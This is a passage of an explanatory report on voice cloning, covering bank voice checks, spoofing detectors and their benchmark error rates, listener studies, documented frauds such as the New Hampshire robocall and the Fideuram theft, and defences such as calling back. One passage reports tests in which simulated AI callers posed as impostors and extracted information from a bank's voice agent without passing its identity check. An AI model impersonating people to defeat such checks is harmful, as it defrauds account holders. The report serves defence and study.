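The alternatives to voice also have problems. Daon considers security questions unreliable. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) warns that AI can imitate behaviour as well as voices and faces. A fraudster may therefore type at an ordinary pace, which could make the typing analysis that Mortensen recommends less reliable too.

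Extra checks can also shut out legitimate customers. O'Connor (2026) argues in *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore* that banks have inadvertently made it harder for many disabled people to reach their accounts by requiring several proofs of identity. A voice check may be easier for someone who has trouble reading a code from a screen, but useless to someone who cannot speak clearly. This is a reason to offer customers a choice of methods, though having a choice does not make voices any harder to clone.

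### What suppliers and banks do now

Amazon has left the market. It launched its Voice ID service in 2021, stopped accepting new customers on 20 May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. In its notice to customers, Amazon wrote only that it had decided to end support "after careful consideration".

Amazon's decision to end support for voice biometrics does not show that voice checks are insecure. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) reports that Amazon directed its customers to another company's voice authentication, and that customers could transfer their callers' biometric data to it. Simon Marchand, a consultant on fraud and biometrics, told the publication that Amazon lacked expertise in the field and had not invested enough.

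CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* gives another explanation. Voice biometrics for call centres has always been a niche business, and many companies avoid it because of its cost and the demands of privacy law. Amazon, Google and even Microsoft, which had 80 to 90 per cent of the market when it acquired Nuance in 2022, could abandon it without losing much revenue.

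Microsoft appeared to be leaving too. CX Today quotes a commentator named Smallman, who suggested that Nuance's voice product, Gatekeeper, had not officially been on sale since July 2024, although companies were still buying and using it. Smallman was 95 per cent sure that within five years it would look very different or be gone.

In August 2026, however, Microsoft announced new voice biometrics for its call centre software. The feature lets companies enrol and verify callers who are speaking to an AI agent or to a person. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a notice dated 12 August, gives 15 September as the general release date. A second notice, dated a day later, gives 31 August as the start of a public preview.

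Both notices present the feature as part of a multi-factor strategy that also includes one-time passwords and security questions, but they describe the one-time passwords as optional. A company that buys the software may therefore still have to decide how much to rely on voice, as Amazon's customers did when they chose whether to switch on spoofing detection.

Banks have not abandoned voice checks either. Lloyds, whose system Cox got past in 2023, still offers Voice ID on its website, as does Halifax. Kamel and colleagues list JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and TD Bank among the large institutions that have adopted voice authentication, though their account of the industry relies partly on press reports. As Amazon was withdrawing in 2025, Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts, which has nearly 200,000 members, was preparing to adopt a system from another supplier, Illuma. Illuma said members would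 be able to access their accounts "with just their voice".

Many institutions have changed other parts of their defences. American Banker surveyed 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in March and April 2025. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and adjusted their processes, 47 per cent were preparing for them, and 20 per cent had no formal plan. The survey covered deepfakes in general, so it does not show how many institutions had changed or dropped their voice checks.

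European regulators may push banks further in this direction. Kamel and colleagues report that regulators have questioned whether voice alone meets the legal standard for authenticating payments, because it can be spoofed. The researchers believe these doubts are leading towards rules that would require a second factor. Banks could still use voice as one factor under such rules, whereas the NIST guideline excludes it altogether.

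## Telling synthetic speech from human speech

A bank that keeps its voice check, or anyone who answers a call from a familiar voice, needs to know whether a person is speaking. Three defences can help at different stages. A speaker can add protective noise to a recording before anyone clones the voice. The maker of a text-to-speech system can watermark speech as the system generates it. The recipient of a call or recording can run a spoofing detector to judge whether the speech is human.

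Protective noise works only if the person whose voice is at risk adds it to their recordings, and a watermark works only if whoever generates the speech cooperates. The recipient can use a detector without help from either, so only a detector can work against a fraudster who copied a voice from an unprotected recording with software that adds no watermark.

### Protective noise

Protective noise is a barely audible change to a recording that shifts the speaker embedding many cloning systems compute from it. According to *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), listeners should still recognise the speaker in the protected recording, but a clone made from it should sound like someone else and fail a speaker verification check.

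Protective noise works only if the speaker has added it to every recording that a cloner could obtain. Cloning takes only a few seconds of speech, so one unprotected old video may be enough. The noise also has to work on cloning systems unknown to the speaker and survive later processing of the file. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, set out both requirements for a related kind of noise, which is meant to stop people from using a recording to animate a face. Protection may also weaken over time, because the noise in a published recording stays the same while cloning systems improve.

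Fan and colleagues tested three kinds of protective noise against six cloning methods and found that a determined attacker can considerably weaken the protection. They warn that it may give people a false sense of security. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), Simon King, a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, considers it unclear whether such noise could ever protect against all cloning systems. The noise may still deter a casual cloner who gives up after one poor result.

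### Watermarks

A watermark is an inaudible signal in synthetic audio that software can recognise. King describes a recent system that embeds the watermark with a neural network trained to make it survive compression, added noise and known removal methods. Attackers can still weaken watermarks, so audio with no detectable watermark may once have had one.

A missing watermark is also weak evidence that speech is human because the speech may come from a system that never adds watermarks, or from one whose watermark the recipient's software cannot read. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave its output unmarked, even where the law requires synthetic speech to be labelled. King calls watermarking a mature technology but notes that outsiders can hardly tell how many speech products use it.

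Watermarks are more useful for identifying speech from cooperative sources. For example, a film company that dubs an actor's voice could mark the result, and a video platform could then label it automatically. But a watermark shows only that software produced the speech, not whether the actor agreed to it.

### How a detector reaches its verdict

According to King, all current spoofing detectors have two basic parts. The first extracts features, which are measurements of the sound. Engineers designed some of these by hand, while others come from neural networks trained on large amounts of human speech. The second part is a classifier, which uses the features to score the recording. Developers usually train it on recordings labelled as human or synthetic. The user chooses a threshold, and the detector flags speech that scores on the synthetic side of it.

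The best detectors rely mostly on faint traces that the synthesiser leaves in the waveform, and much less on things a listener might notice, such as odd intonation. They can therefore catch speech that sounds natural, but they also depend on the traces in their training examples.

A detector can mistake synthetic speech for human speech, or human speech for synthetic. As in speaker verification, moving the threshold makes one kind of error less common and the other more common. The equal error rate is the value of the two error rates at the threshold where they are equal. At an equal error rate of 5 per cent, the detector accepts 5 of every 100 synthetic recordings as human and flags 5 of every 100 human recordings as synthetic. The rate is 0 per cent for a perfect detector and 50 per cent for guessing.

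Flaws in a test can make this figure look better than it should. In two earlier collections from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for spoofing detectors, the human recordings had longer silences at the beginning and end than the synthetic ones, so a detector could do well by measuring silence. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) explain in *ASVspoof 5* that the organisers removed these silences from the test recordings for the latest edition.

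The traces may also become less informative. Some newer audio compression uses neural networks that leave traces similar to a synthesiser's. King thinks such compression may become common in online video and internet calls. Ordinary human speech would then contain some of the traces that detectors now treat as suspicious.

### Speech from unfamiliar synthesisers

Hong and colleagues, who cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers to test speaker verification, used the same recordings to test detectors. They trained each detector on 30 of the speakers, tuned it on another 10, and tested it on the last 10. Their best detector used features from a network trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. Its equal error rate was 0.83 per cent, compared with 12.43 per cent for an older detector that used hand-designed features.

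The detector had been trained on speech from the same three cloning systems used in the test, though not on the ten test speakers. Hong and colleagues therefore assembled a second test with speech from eight recent text-to-speech systems not used in training. The equal error rate rose to 24.84 per cent, about thirty times the rate in the first test.

The second test was small, with 157 human and 169 synthetic recordings. At an equal error rate of 24.84 per cent, the detector misclassified about 39 of the human recordings and 42 of the synthetic ones. Another sample of this size could easily give an error rate several percentage points higher or lower, but chance cannot explain a rise from less than 1 per cent to about 25 per cent.

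Variety of speakers did little to prepare the detector for this. Training on thousands of voices from the same three systems would probably have left it with much the same weakness, because the data would still have contained traces of only those three. Testers of an audio language model need speakers who vary as its users do. Developers of a detector need them too, because the detector must recognise all kinds of human speech, but they also need examples from many synthesisers.

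The synthesisers' unfamiliarity alone does not account for the 24.84 per cent. Hong and colleagues also ran the detector, which they had trained only on Mandarin, on two English collections from the 2021 ASVspoof challenge. The synthesisers in those collections were also new to the detector, yet its equal error rates were 3.48 and 4.59 per cent. The eight recent systems may have been harder to detect because their traces were fainter or less like the ones it had learned.

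Background noise also caused many errors. When the researchers added noise with a tenth of the power of the speech, the equal error rate rose from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent. Training a version of the detector on recordings with simulated noise and distortion lowered the rate to 2.55 per cent on noisy speech and 0.53 per cent on clean speech. Noise is an easier problem than new synthesisers because developers can add noise to their training recordings in advance, but they can't collect examples from a synthesiser that hasn't been built yet.

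### Results from public challenges

ASVspoof 5 tested detectors on a much larger scale, with English audiobook recordings from almost 2,000 speakers who used their own equipment. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 53 teams. The main test had about 139,000 human and 542,000 synthetic recordings, and its 16 types of synthetic speech did not appear in the training data. Teams that could use outside data and networks trained on huge amounts of human speech did considerably better than teams limited to the organisers' training data.

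Teams without outside data had the most trouble detecting speech from an older system that joins recorded fragments, and the least trouble with speech from two recent cloning systems. With outside data, the older system's speech became some of the easiest to detect. How natural speech sounds to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for software to detect.

After the challenge, the organisers asked the five best teams that had used outside data to run their detectors on other collections, and four agreed. Each collection supplied 3,000 human and 3,000 synthetic recordings. One collection, In-the-Wild, has recordings of 58 celebrities and politicians from social networks and video platforms. The table gives the lowest and highest equal error rates among the four detectors, in per cent.

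| Recordings | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4 | 12.3 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3 | 26.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, attacks on voice checks | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9 | 14.7 |

The detectors had adapted to the ASVspoof 5 collection, including its recording conditions and its particular synthesisers. Better synthesis cannot explain their higher error rates, because the rates more than doubled even on synthetic speech from 2015.

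Wang and colleagues trained another detector on different combinations of three ASVspoof collections and tested it on 14 sets of recordings. It did best when trained on two of the collections, with an equal error rate of 12.65 per cent across all the sets combined and rates on individual sets ranging from less than 2 to almost 26 per cent. Adding the third collection made the overall result slightly worse.

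Commercial detectors have since done far better on the ASVspoof 5 recordings. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about one such product, cites a leaderboard run by academics on which four companies' detectors have equal error rates between 0.38 and 0.79 per cent. But the collection dates from 2024, and King warns that public test recordings can end up in developers' training data. The leaderboard results therefore do not show how well these products would detect speech from a new synthesiser.

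### Recordings from real use

Tests with more realistic recordings suggest that detectors can have as much trouble recognising human speech as synthetic speech. *AT-ADD* (2026) describes a challenge that combined recent, unfamiliar synthesisers with human recordings from many devices, places and languages. A companion paper, also titled *AT-ADD* (2026), gives separate results for each source of human speech. On the hardest source, the leading detectors correctly accepted between 17 and 80 per cent of the recordings as human.

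The detector that accepted only 17 per cent was good at catching synthetic speech, but largely because it flagged so much speech. All the leading systems did much better on several other collections of human speech. The teams could train only on data from the organisers, so commercial products may make fewer of these mistakes.

Other researchers have collected recordings from the places where people encounter fakes. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gathered 28 hours of real and fake speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven platforms. They tested three kinds of detector, including audio language models, and all performed significantly worse on these recordings than on standard tests.

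Live calls distort speech further. Conferencing software compresses speech and suppresses background noise, often by methods unknown to the detector's developer. This processing can alter the traces that a detector relies on. Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, sent speech through Zoom and other platforms and paired each recording with its original, producing about 600 hours of material. Developers can use such pairs to train detectors on speech that conferencing software has processed.

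### When nearly all callers are human

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if synthetic calls are rare. Suppose that one call in 1,000 to a bank is synthetic. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 would be synthetic and 99,900 human. A detector that misses 0.83 per cent of synthetic calls and wrongly flags 0.83 per cent of human ones would flag about 99 synthetic calls and 829 human ones, so only about 1 flagged call in 9 would be synthetic.

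At an error rate of 24.84 per cent, it flags about 75 synthetic calls and 24,815 human ones, so about 1 flagged call in 330 is synthetic. In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are synthetic and *e* is the error rate, the share of flagged calls that are synthetic is:

*p*(1 − *e*) / (*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*)

The result depends heavily on *p*. The ASVspoof 5 organisers assumed that 5 per cent of speech was synthetic when weighting the two kinds of error. With that share, about 6 in 7 flagged calls would be synthetic at the lower error rate and about 1 in 7 at the higher rate.

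The organisers also assumed that accepting a synthetic recording costs ten times as much as wrongly flagging a human one. If each false alarm costs one unit, the 100,000 calls would cost the bank 1,000 units without a detector, because all 100 synthetic calls would get through. The detector with the lower error rate would reduce the cost to about 840 units. The one with the higher rate would raise it to about 25,000, so the bank would be better off without it.

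A bank could reasonably use other figures. If a flag only leads to one more security question, a missed clone, which can empty an account, may do hundreds of times as much harm as a false alarm. The bank can also move the threshold to flag fewer human callers, but more clones will then get through.

A bank has to set the threshold before it knows which calls are synthetic, whereas an equal error rate is calculated with a threshold chosen afterwards, when the correct answers are available. If a new synthesiser appeared and the bank left its threshold unchanged, false alarms would not increase, because human callers would sound the same as before, but the detector could miss many more than a quarter of the new clones. The calculation with 24.84 per cent therefore illustrates a weak detector in general and does not predict what would happen at a particular bank.

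A detector that ranks recordings well does not necessarily have a usable threshold either. One ASVspoof 5 entry separated human from synthetic speech better than any other that used outside data. But its scores were on the wrong scale for the organisers' preset threshold, so it classified every recording the same way. Wang and colleagues largely fixed this by converting the scores to another scale, which is much easier than building a better detector.

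False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly among customers. The *AT-ADD* results suggest that they are more common in certain recording conditions, so the same person may be flagged on call after call because of a particular telephone or a noisy home. If a customer has lost their voice and speaks through a text-to-speech device, the detector would correctly identify the speech as synthetic, but this would not justify treating the customer as an impostor.

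### How well people can tell

Most people who receive a call have no detector and must judge by ear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how well people can do this, using recordings of 220 Americans and ElevenLabs clones of their voices. In one experiment, 300 listeners heard one recording at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

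The detector that Hong and colleagues tested on unfamiliar synthesisers was correct about 75 per cent of the time. Even at its weakest, detection software may therefore do better than people, though the study of people used different recordings.

Longer recordings and spontaneous speech were easier for the listeners to judge. The average recording lasted only about five seconds, so people might do better in a long conversation. Earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues cite found accuracies of 70 to 80 per cent, but with less advanced cloning.

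A second experiment is more relevant to deception, because the researchers did not tell the 304 listeners that any of the voices might be synthetic. The listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person's voice, the median listener answered "same" 83 per cent of the time. The median was 100 per cent for two real recordings of one person and 11 per cent for real recordings of two people with similar voices.

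Most listeners therefore accepted most clones as the real person, but they noticed a difference more often than with genuine recordings. The listeners did not know the speakers, so a close relative might notice more. But the listeners were comparing two recordings, which a relative who gets an alarming call would not be doing.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked whether voice clones might sound more human than real people, as some AI-generated faces look more human than real ones. Fifty British listeners rated 40 human voices and clones of the same people. The clones could sound as real as the human voices, but they did not sound more real overall. The team had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from the recordings, which may have taken away useful clues. The ratings date from October 2024, so they do not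 cover the newest synthesisers.

*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training did not make listeners better at telling synthetic voices from human ones, although it changed how their brains responded to both. The researchers hope that more specialised training could teach people to use the differences their brains already register.

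## Cloned and synthetic voices in fraud and impersonation

Fraudsters can use synthetic voices on a large scale by sending one recording to thousands of people, cloning a voice that a particular victim will trust, or having software hold many live conversations at once.

These methods leave very different amounts of evidence. A recording sent to thousands of people leaves voicemails and telephone records, while a call to one person may leave only that person's memory of it. The best-documented cases may therefore not be typical or the most costly.

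### One recording, thousands of calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall with a recorded voice resembling President Joe Biden's. The message suggested that people who voted in the primary would lose their chance to vote in November. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) puts the number of calls at 9,581.

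Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the calls. An acquaintance made the recording with ElevenLabs' software for $150, or about a cent and a half per call. Kramer could have used the same recording for a million calls, so the cost of cloning hardly limited the campaign. The caller ID falsely showed the household number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a campaign for Biden and had nothing to do with the recording.

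The evidence in this case is unusually good because investigators traced the calls from one telephone company to the next and obtained the emails and payment records behind them, and because Kramer admitted his role. But a count of calls does not show how many people heard the message or whether anyone stayed home because of it.

The legal outcomes were mixed:

- In August 2024, Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC had originally sought $2 million, WBUR (2024) reported.
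- In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the misleading caller ID. That offence does not depend on what a call says, although the regulator noted that a cloned voice can be further evidence of an intent to deceive.
- In June 2025, a jury found Kramer not guilty on all charges, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The charges were voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.
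- Five months later, a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters who had sued, and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Kramer had not appeared in court, so the judge decided the case by default.

Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the fine, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. At his criminal trial, he testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll that the national party had not approved. He was acquitted, but he did not dispute that the voice was cloned.

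Fraudsters also use the voices of famous people to get money. In October 2026, the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices before the US midterm elections to steal money and voters' data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment frauds that use generated voices and videos of celebrities and chief executives. Neither source separates losses caused by synthetic voices from other losses.

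### A voice chosen for the victim

Impostors can also imitate a public figure's voice to deceive a small group of people who have reason to expect a message from that person. In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April. They sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages, often to current or former officials and their contacts, and tried to build rapport before gaining access to the recipients' personal accounts. They could then use one official's account to deceive that official's contacts.

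The FBI issued a second warning in December, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), which dates the activity back to 2023 and includes officials' relatives and acquaintances among the targets. The impostors posed as White House and Cabinet officials, members of Congress and senior state officials. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025), they discussed current events, asked about US policy, proposed meetings, and requested personal documents or money.

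The change in the starting date from April 2025 to 2023 suggests that some of the activity went unrecognised for a long time, though the second warning may cover a wider range of incidents. The size of the campaign is also unclear. techpartner.news' *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* reports that in May 2025 the FBI did not immediately answer questions about how many people had received messages, or whether the impostors were criminals or worked for a state. The warnings are good evidence that the impersonation happened, but they are less detailed than the records of the New Hampshire calls.

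The largest reported loss from a single victim was at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. Fraudsters stole €95 million ($108 million), according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A phone call from someone who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm then seemed to confirm the request. The chairman had the finance department send the money abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

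Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which helped recover about €53 million. About €36 million was still missing in September. These sums total about €89 million, so about €6 million of the loss is unexplained in the report.

The account comes from two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) also describes a cloned voice, along with WhatsApp messages and emails, but may rely on the same original report in the newspaper Corriere della Sera. Reuters does not mention a recording of the call or explain how its sources know that AI produced the voice. A good human mimic could have given the chairman the same impression. The evidence is therefore stronger for the theft than for the use of cloning, although cloning is plausible.

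Reuters reports that in 2025 fraudsters imitated an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. The money was later recovered in full.

In a much larger case now before the American courts, three men allegedly posed as chief executives and lawyers to get accounting staff to make large transfers (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*). WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026) describes the charges as federal and mentions a new Justice Department task force on this kind of fraud. The charges are still allegations, and "deepfakes" can include video as well as voices.

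In both the Italian and the American case, the impostors reportedly posed as a chief executive and a lawyer. In a similar 2019 fraud on a British subsidiary, the caller imitated the head of the parent company. Fraudsters in such cases still have to research one company and prepare for a few calls, so cloning saves them only part of the work. It is worth the effort to them because a single payment may bring in millions.

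### Live conversations held by machines

None of these frauds required software that could hold a conversation. New Hampshire voters heard a recording, and the officials' contacts received messages. In the Fideuram case, a person could have spoken through voice conversion software.

A human caller can talk to only one victim at a time, so large frauds need many workers. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to run investment scams, according to the FBI. Software that could hold a phone conversation would not be limited to one victim at a time.

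The FBI also reports that investment scammers use AI to quickly generate thousands of different conversations. It does not say that these conversations are spoken, and such scams usually begin with text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps. This passage is therefore good evidence that scammers automate writing, but weak evidence that they automate phone calls.

The technology for automated calls exists. In the Veris AI tests, simulated callers stayed in the role of an impostor for a whole call and often got information from a bank's voice agent without passing its identity check.

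However, those results do not measure how often a machine would deceive a person. The bank's agent was also software, with weaknesses that a human employee might not share. Some test platforms also pause the call to hide the caller's delays, which a real victim would hear as odd silences. Faster models reduce these delays, but even a convincing voice that answers quickly may not persuade a victim to send money.

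### What the official figures count

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than 1 million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of over $3.5 billion, according to its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). These figures cover all impostor scams, whether or not they used AI. The scammers reached people through channels including text message, telephone, email, social media and search results, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*.

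Reported losses rose by nearly 20 per cent in 2025, but voice cloning may not have caused any of that increase. Reports of scammers posing as government bodies rose by 40 per cent, and the FTC attributes that rise partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice.

The FBI's report on 2025, published in April 2026, lists 22,364 "AI related" complaints with losses of $893,346,472. The category covers any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It makes up 2.2 per cent of all complaints to the centre and 4.3 per cent of the losses. People aged 60 or over filed 14 per cent of the AI-related complaints but reported 39 per cent of the money lost in them.

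The table compares losses in AI-related complaints with total losses for five types of crime, in millions of dollars. The percentages are calculated from the FBI's figures.

| Crime | All losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 2,135 | 19 | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 929 | 19 | 2.0% |
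| Government impersonation | 798 | 7 | 0.9% |

Business email compromise is fraud in which criminals use hacked or imitated communications to get payments from companies. Despite its name, it can include phone calls and online meetings. The breakdown of AI-related complaints by crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and about $799 million of the losses.

Most of the $893 million comes from investment fraud, in which fraudsters may have used AI to write messages, make a video or imitate a celebrity. Victims reported losing over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. This is the closest figure to a loss from voice cloning, and it is well under 1 per cent of the AI-related total. The FBI describes these as scams that use voice cloning, but it is unclear whether every complaint involved a cloned voice, because a caller could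 run the same fraud by crying over a poor phone connection.

A few large cases could change these totals considerably. Losses from AI-related business email compromise came to $30 million across 135 complaints. The reported theft from Fideuram is more than three times that amount, and the alleged $129 million fraud is more than four times. Those cases may fall in different years or outside the FBI's statistics, but they show that a single annual total is weak evidence of the trend in corporate fraud.

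The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints and losses of more than $1.6 billion between January 2025 and July 2026. These figures include scams whether or not they used AI. The scammers mainly telephone their victims, often from what appears to be a government number.

### Why the counts miss synthetic voices

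In 2025, only 260 of 32,424 complaints about government impersonation, or 0.8 per cent, mentioned AI. One explanation is that nearly all the callers were people speaking in their own voices, which is possible because the fraud does not require a familiar voice. But a victim who has never heard a particular police officer speak would also have little chance of noticing that the voice was synthetic.

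Familiar voices are hard to judge too. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners who did not expect synthetic speech usually accepted a clone as the real person. Victims are also likely to be frightened or rushed, and may not suspect anything until the money is gone.

By the time the police hear of the fraud, there may be no recording to examine. If there is one, a detector may misclassify it, especially if the speech was made with a new synthesiser or recorded over a poor telephone line. Investigators often need evidence from the fraudster's side instead. In New Hampshire, they had the emails with the recording attached, a record of the payment and Kramer's own account.

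Several errors affect the official counts, and they do not all point the same way:

- Most victims never complain. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies.
- Some victims complain without realising that the voice was synthetic, so their losses do not appear under AI.
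- Other victims blame AI when the caller was human, or mention AI for some other reason. For example, a fraudster may have sold them shares in a fictional AI company.

The last error could be large if investigators asked every victim whether the voice was artificial. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 fraudulent calls used a synthetic voice, and that victims judged voices as accurately as the listeners who heard single recordings in Barrington and colleagues' experiment. The victims would identify about 61 of the synthetic voices but also label 293 human voices as synthetic. Investigators would then count 354 synthetic calls, more than three times the true number.

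Complaints to the FBI are different, because they rely on victims to mention AI. People who suspected nothing will probably not bring it up, so the count of cloned voices is more likely to be too low than too high, though nobody can say by how much. The FBI takes the gap between AI-related and total investment losses as a sign that many victims do not realise how much AI was involved. That inference is weak, because fraudsters ran investment scams without AI for a long time, and some surely still do.

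SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article about the annual report, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". This is probably right for AI-enabled fraud as a whole, because few victims file complaints, but the figure isn't strictly a minimum, since some complaints may mention AI when none was used. Nor is it a minimum for voice cloning, which accounts for an unknown part of the total.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has tried to account for victims who do not report fraud. It estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This estimate and the group's estimate for all online crime are each about seven times the corresponding FBI figure, which suggests that the group applied much the same correction to both. If so, the AI estimate accounts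 for people who did not report a fraud but not for those who reported one without noticing the AI.

### Authorised calls to a company's own staff

Complaints and prosecutions mostly concern calls that succeeded, so they cannot show how often employees refuse. A company can measure this by having a security firm call its staff in a cloned voice, such as the finance director's. This red teaming of people and procedures tests whether staff make the required checks before they send money or reveal information.

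Permission separates such a test from an attack. The company has to authorise the test and agree its limits in advance, and the person whose voice the testers clone should also consent. The employees who answer cannot know about the particular call, because knowing would change their behaviour. The company can still tell them beforehand that it runs such tests, and the testers can stop before any money moves.

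A fair test also needs comparison calls in which an unfamiliar voice claims the same authority and makes the same request. If a third of employees comply with a cloned voice, some of them might have complied with a stranger too. The comparison would show how much the cloning added. Without it, a high failure rate might be due to a weak payment procedure, which the company would need to fix anyway.

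Even a careful test would show only how one company's staff responded on a few days. A security firm that sells training also has a commercial interest in alarming results, as do the makers of voice agent tests. The most useful finding for the company being tested is usually where the procedure failed, for example because an employee could approve an unusual payment alone.

### Checks that do not depend on the voice

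The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Joint Advisory* (2025) tells people to listen for a flat tone, strange background noises and choppy sentences. These signs may expose a poor clone, but their absence is little evidence that a voice is real now that listeners mistake most good clones for the real person. A bad connection can also make a real relative sound choppy.

The same advisory recommends checking through another channel that the recipient has already confirmed. For suspicious text messages, the FTC similarly advises people to contact the organisation on a number they know is real, rather than using the contact details in the message. Calling back also works for suspicious voice calls, because a fraudster who can imitate a lawyer usually can't answer calls to the lawyer's number. It works equally well whether the voice was cloned, imitated by a person or altered by software, so the recipient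 doesn't have to work out which it was.

The Fideuram case shows why the recipient of a request must choose the channel for verifying it. The chairman received a second contact that seemed to confirm the first, but both came from the fraudsters. If he had called the law firm on a number already in the bank's records, he would probably have reached the real lawyer. Caller ID can't replace such a call because it can be faked. The New Hampshire calls displayed a real person's number, and scammers who pose as officials often display a genuine government number.

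Calling back can fail if the real person does not answer, which is especially hard on someone who believes that a relative is in danger. It can also fail if impostors have taken over the account that the recipient uses for the check, as they tried to do in the campaign against US officials. A call to a colleague or another relative can help in both situations. According to the FBI, scammers who pose as officials often keep victims on the line and urge them not to tell anyone. A demand for secrecy is therefore a good reason to hang up and ask someone.

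Companies can make the check mandatory, so that employees do not have to decide for themselves whether to challenge a senior manager's voice. They can also require a second person to approve large transfers to new accounts. That person needs to verify the request independently, since an approval based on a colleague's report of the same call would add little. These rules delay genuine urgent payments, but when a transfer is worth millions, the possible loss outweighs a short delay.

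The evidence for these defences is mostly indirect. They are based on how the known frauds worked and how poorly people recognise clones, and the official advice does not include measurements of how much they reduce losses. There is more direct evidence that acting quickly after a mistake helps. Fideuram's early alerts helped recover more than half the money, and the FBI says its team for tracing stolen funds depends on victims complaining as quickly as possible.

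## What voice cloning companies check before they copy a voice

A voice cloning company can intervene before anyone has to call back to check a suspicious call. When a customer submits a recording and asks for a copy of the voice, the company can ask whether the speaker agreed, who the customer is and what the copy will say. These checks work only for hosted services, which run on the company's own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer can copy a voice without going through any of them.

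### Consent, identity and ownership

A speaker who consents to cloning agrees to let a particular person or company make a synthetic copy of their voice and use it for particular purposes. An actor might let a publisher clone their voice for one audiobook but object to its use in an advertisement. Similarly, many of the RedVox volunteers agreed to record harmful requests but not to let the researchers publish the recordings.

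A company that checks a customer's identity, for example by looking at a passport, knows who is asking for the clone. If the voice belongs to someone else, the company still doesn't know whether that person consented.

Owning a recording does not show that the speaker agreed to a synthetic copy. A client may hold a voice-over it commissioned for a legitimate purpose, and a film studio may own many hours of an actor's speech. *Voice Cloning Apps Make It Easy for Criminals to Steal Your Voice* (2025), a note on the case by the law firm Pollock Cohen, reports that voice-over actors have sued the cloning company LOVO, alleging that it cloned their voices and sold the results. A customer who confirms having "the right" to use a recording may be confusing ownership with consent in good faith, thinking only of who paid for it.

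### What each check establishes

The weakest check is self-attestation, in which the customer ticks a box or otherwise states that they have permission to copy the voice. This may stop someone who didn't realise they needed permission, and it gives the company a written statement to cite later. But the company learns nothing about the speaker, and the customers it needs to stop are the most likely to lie.

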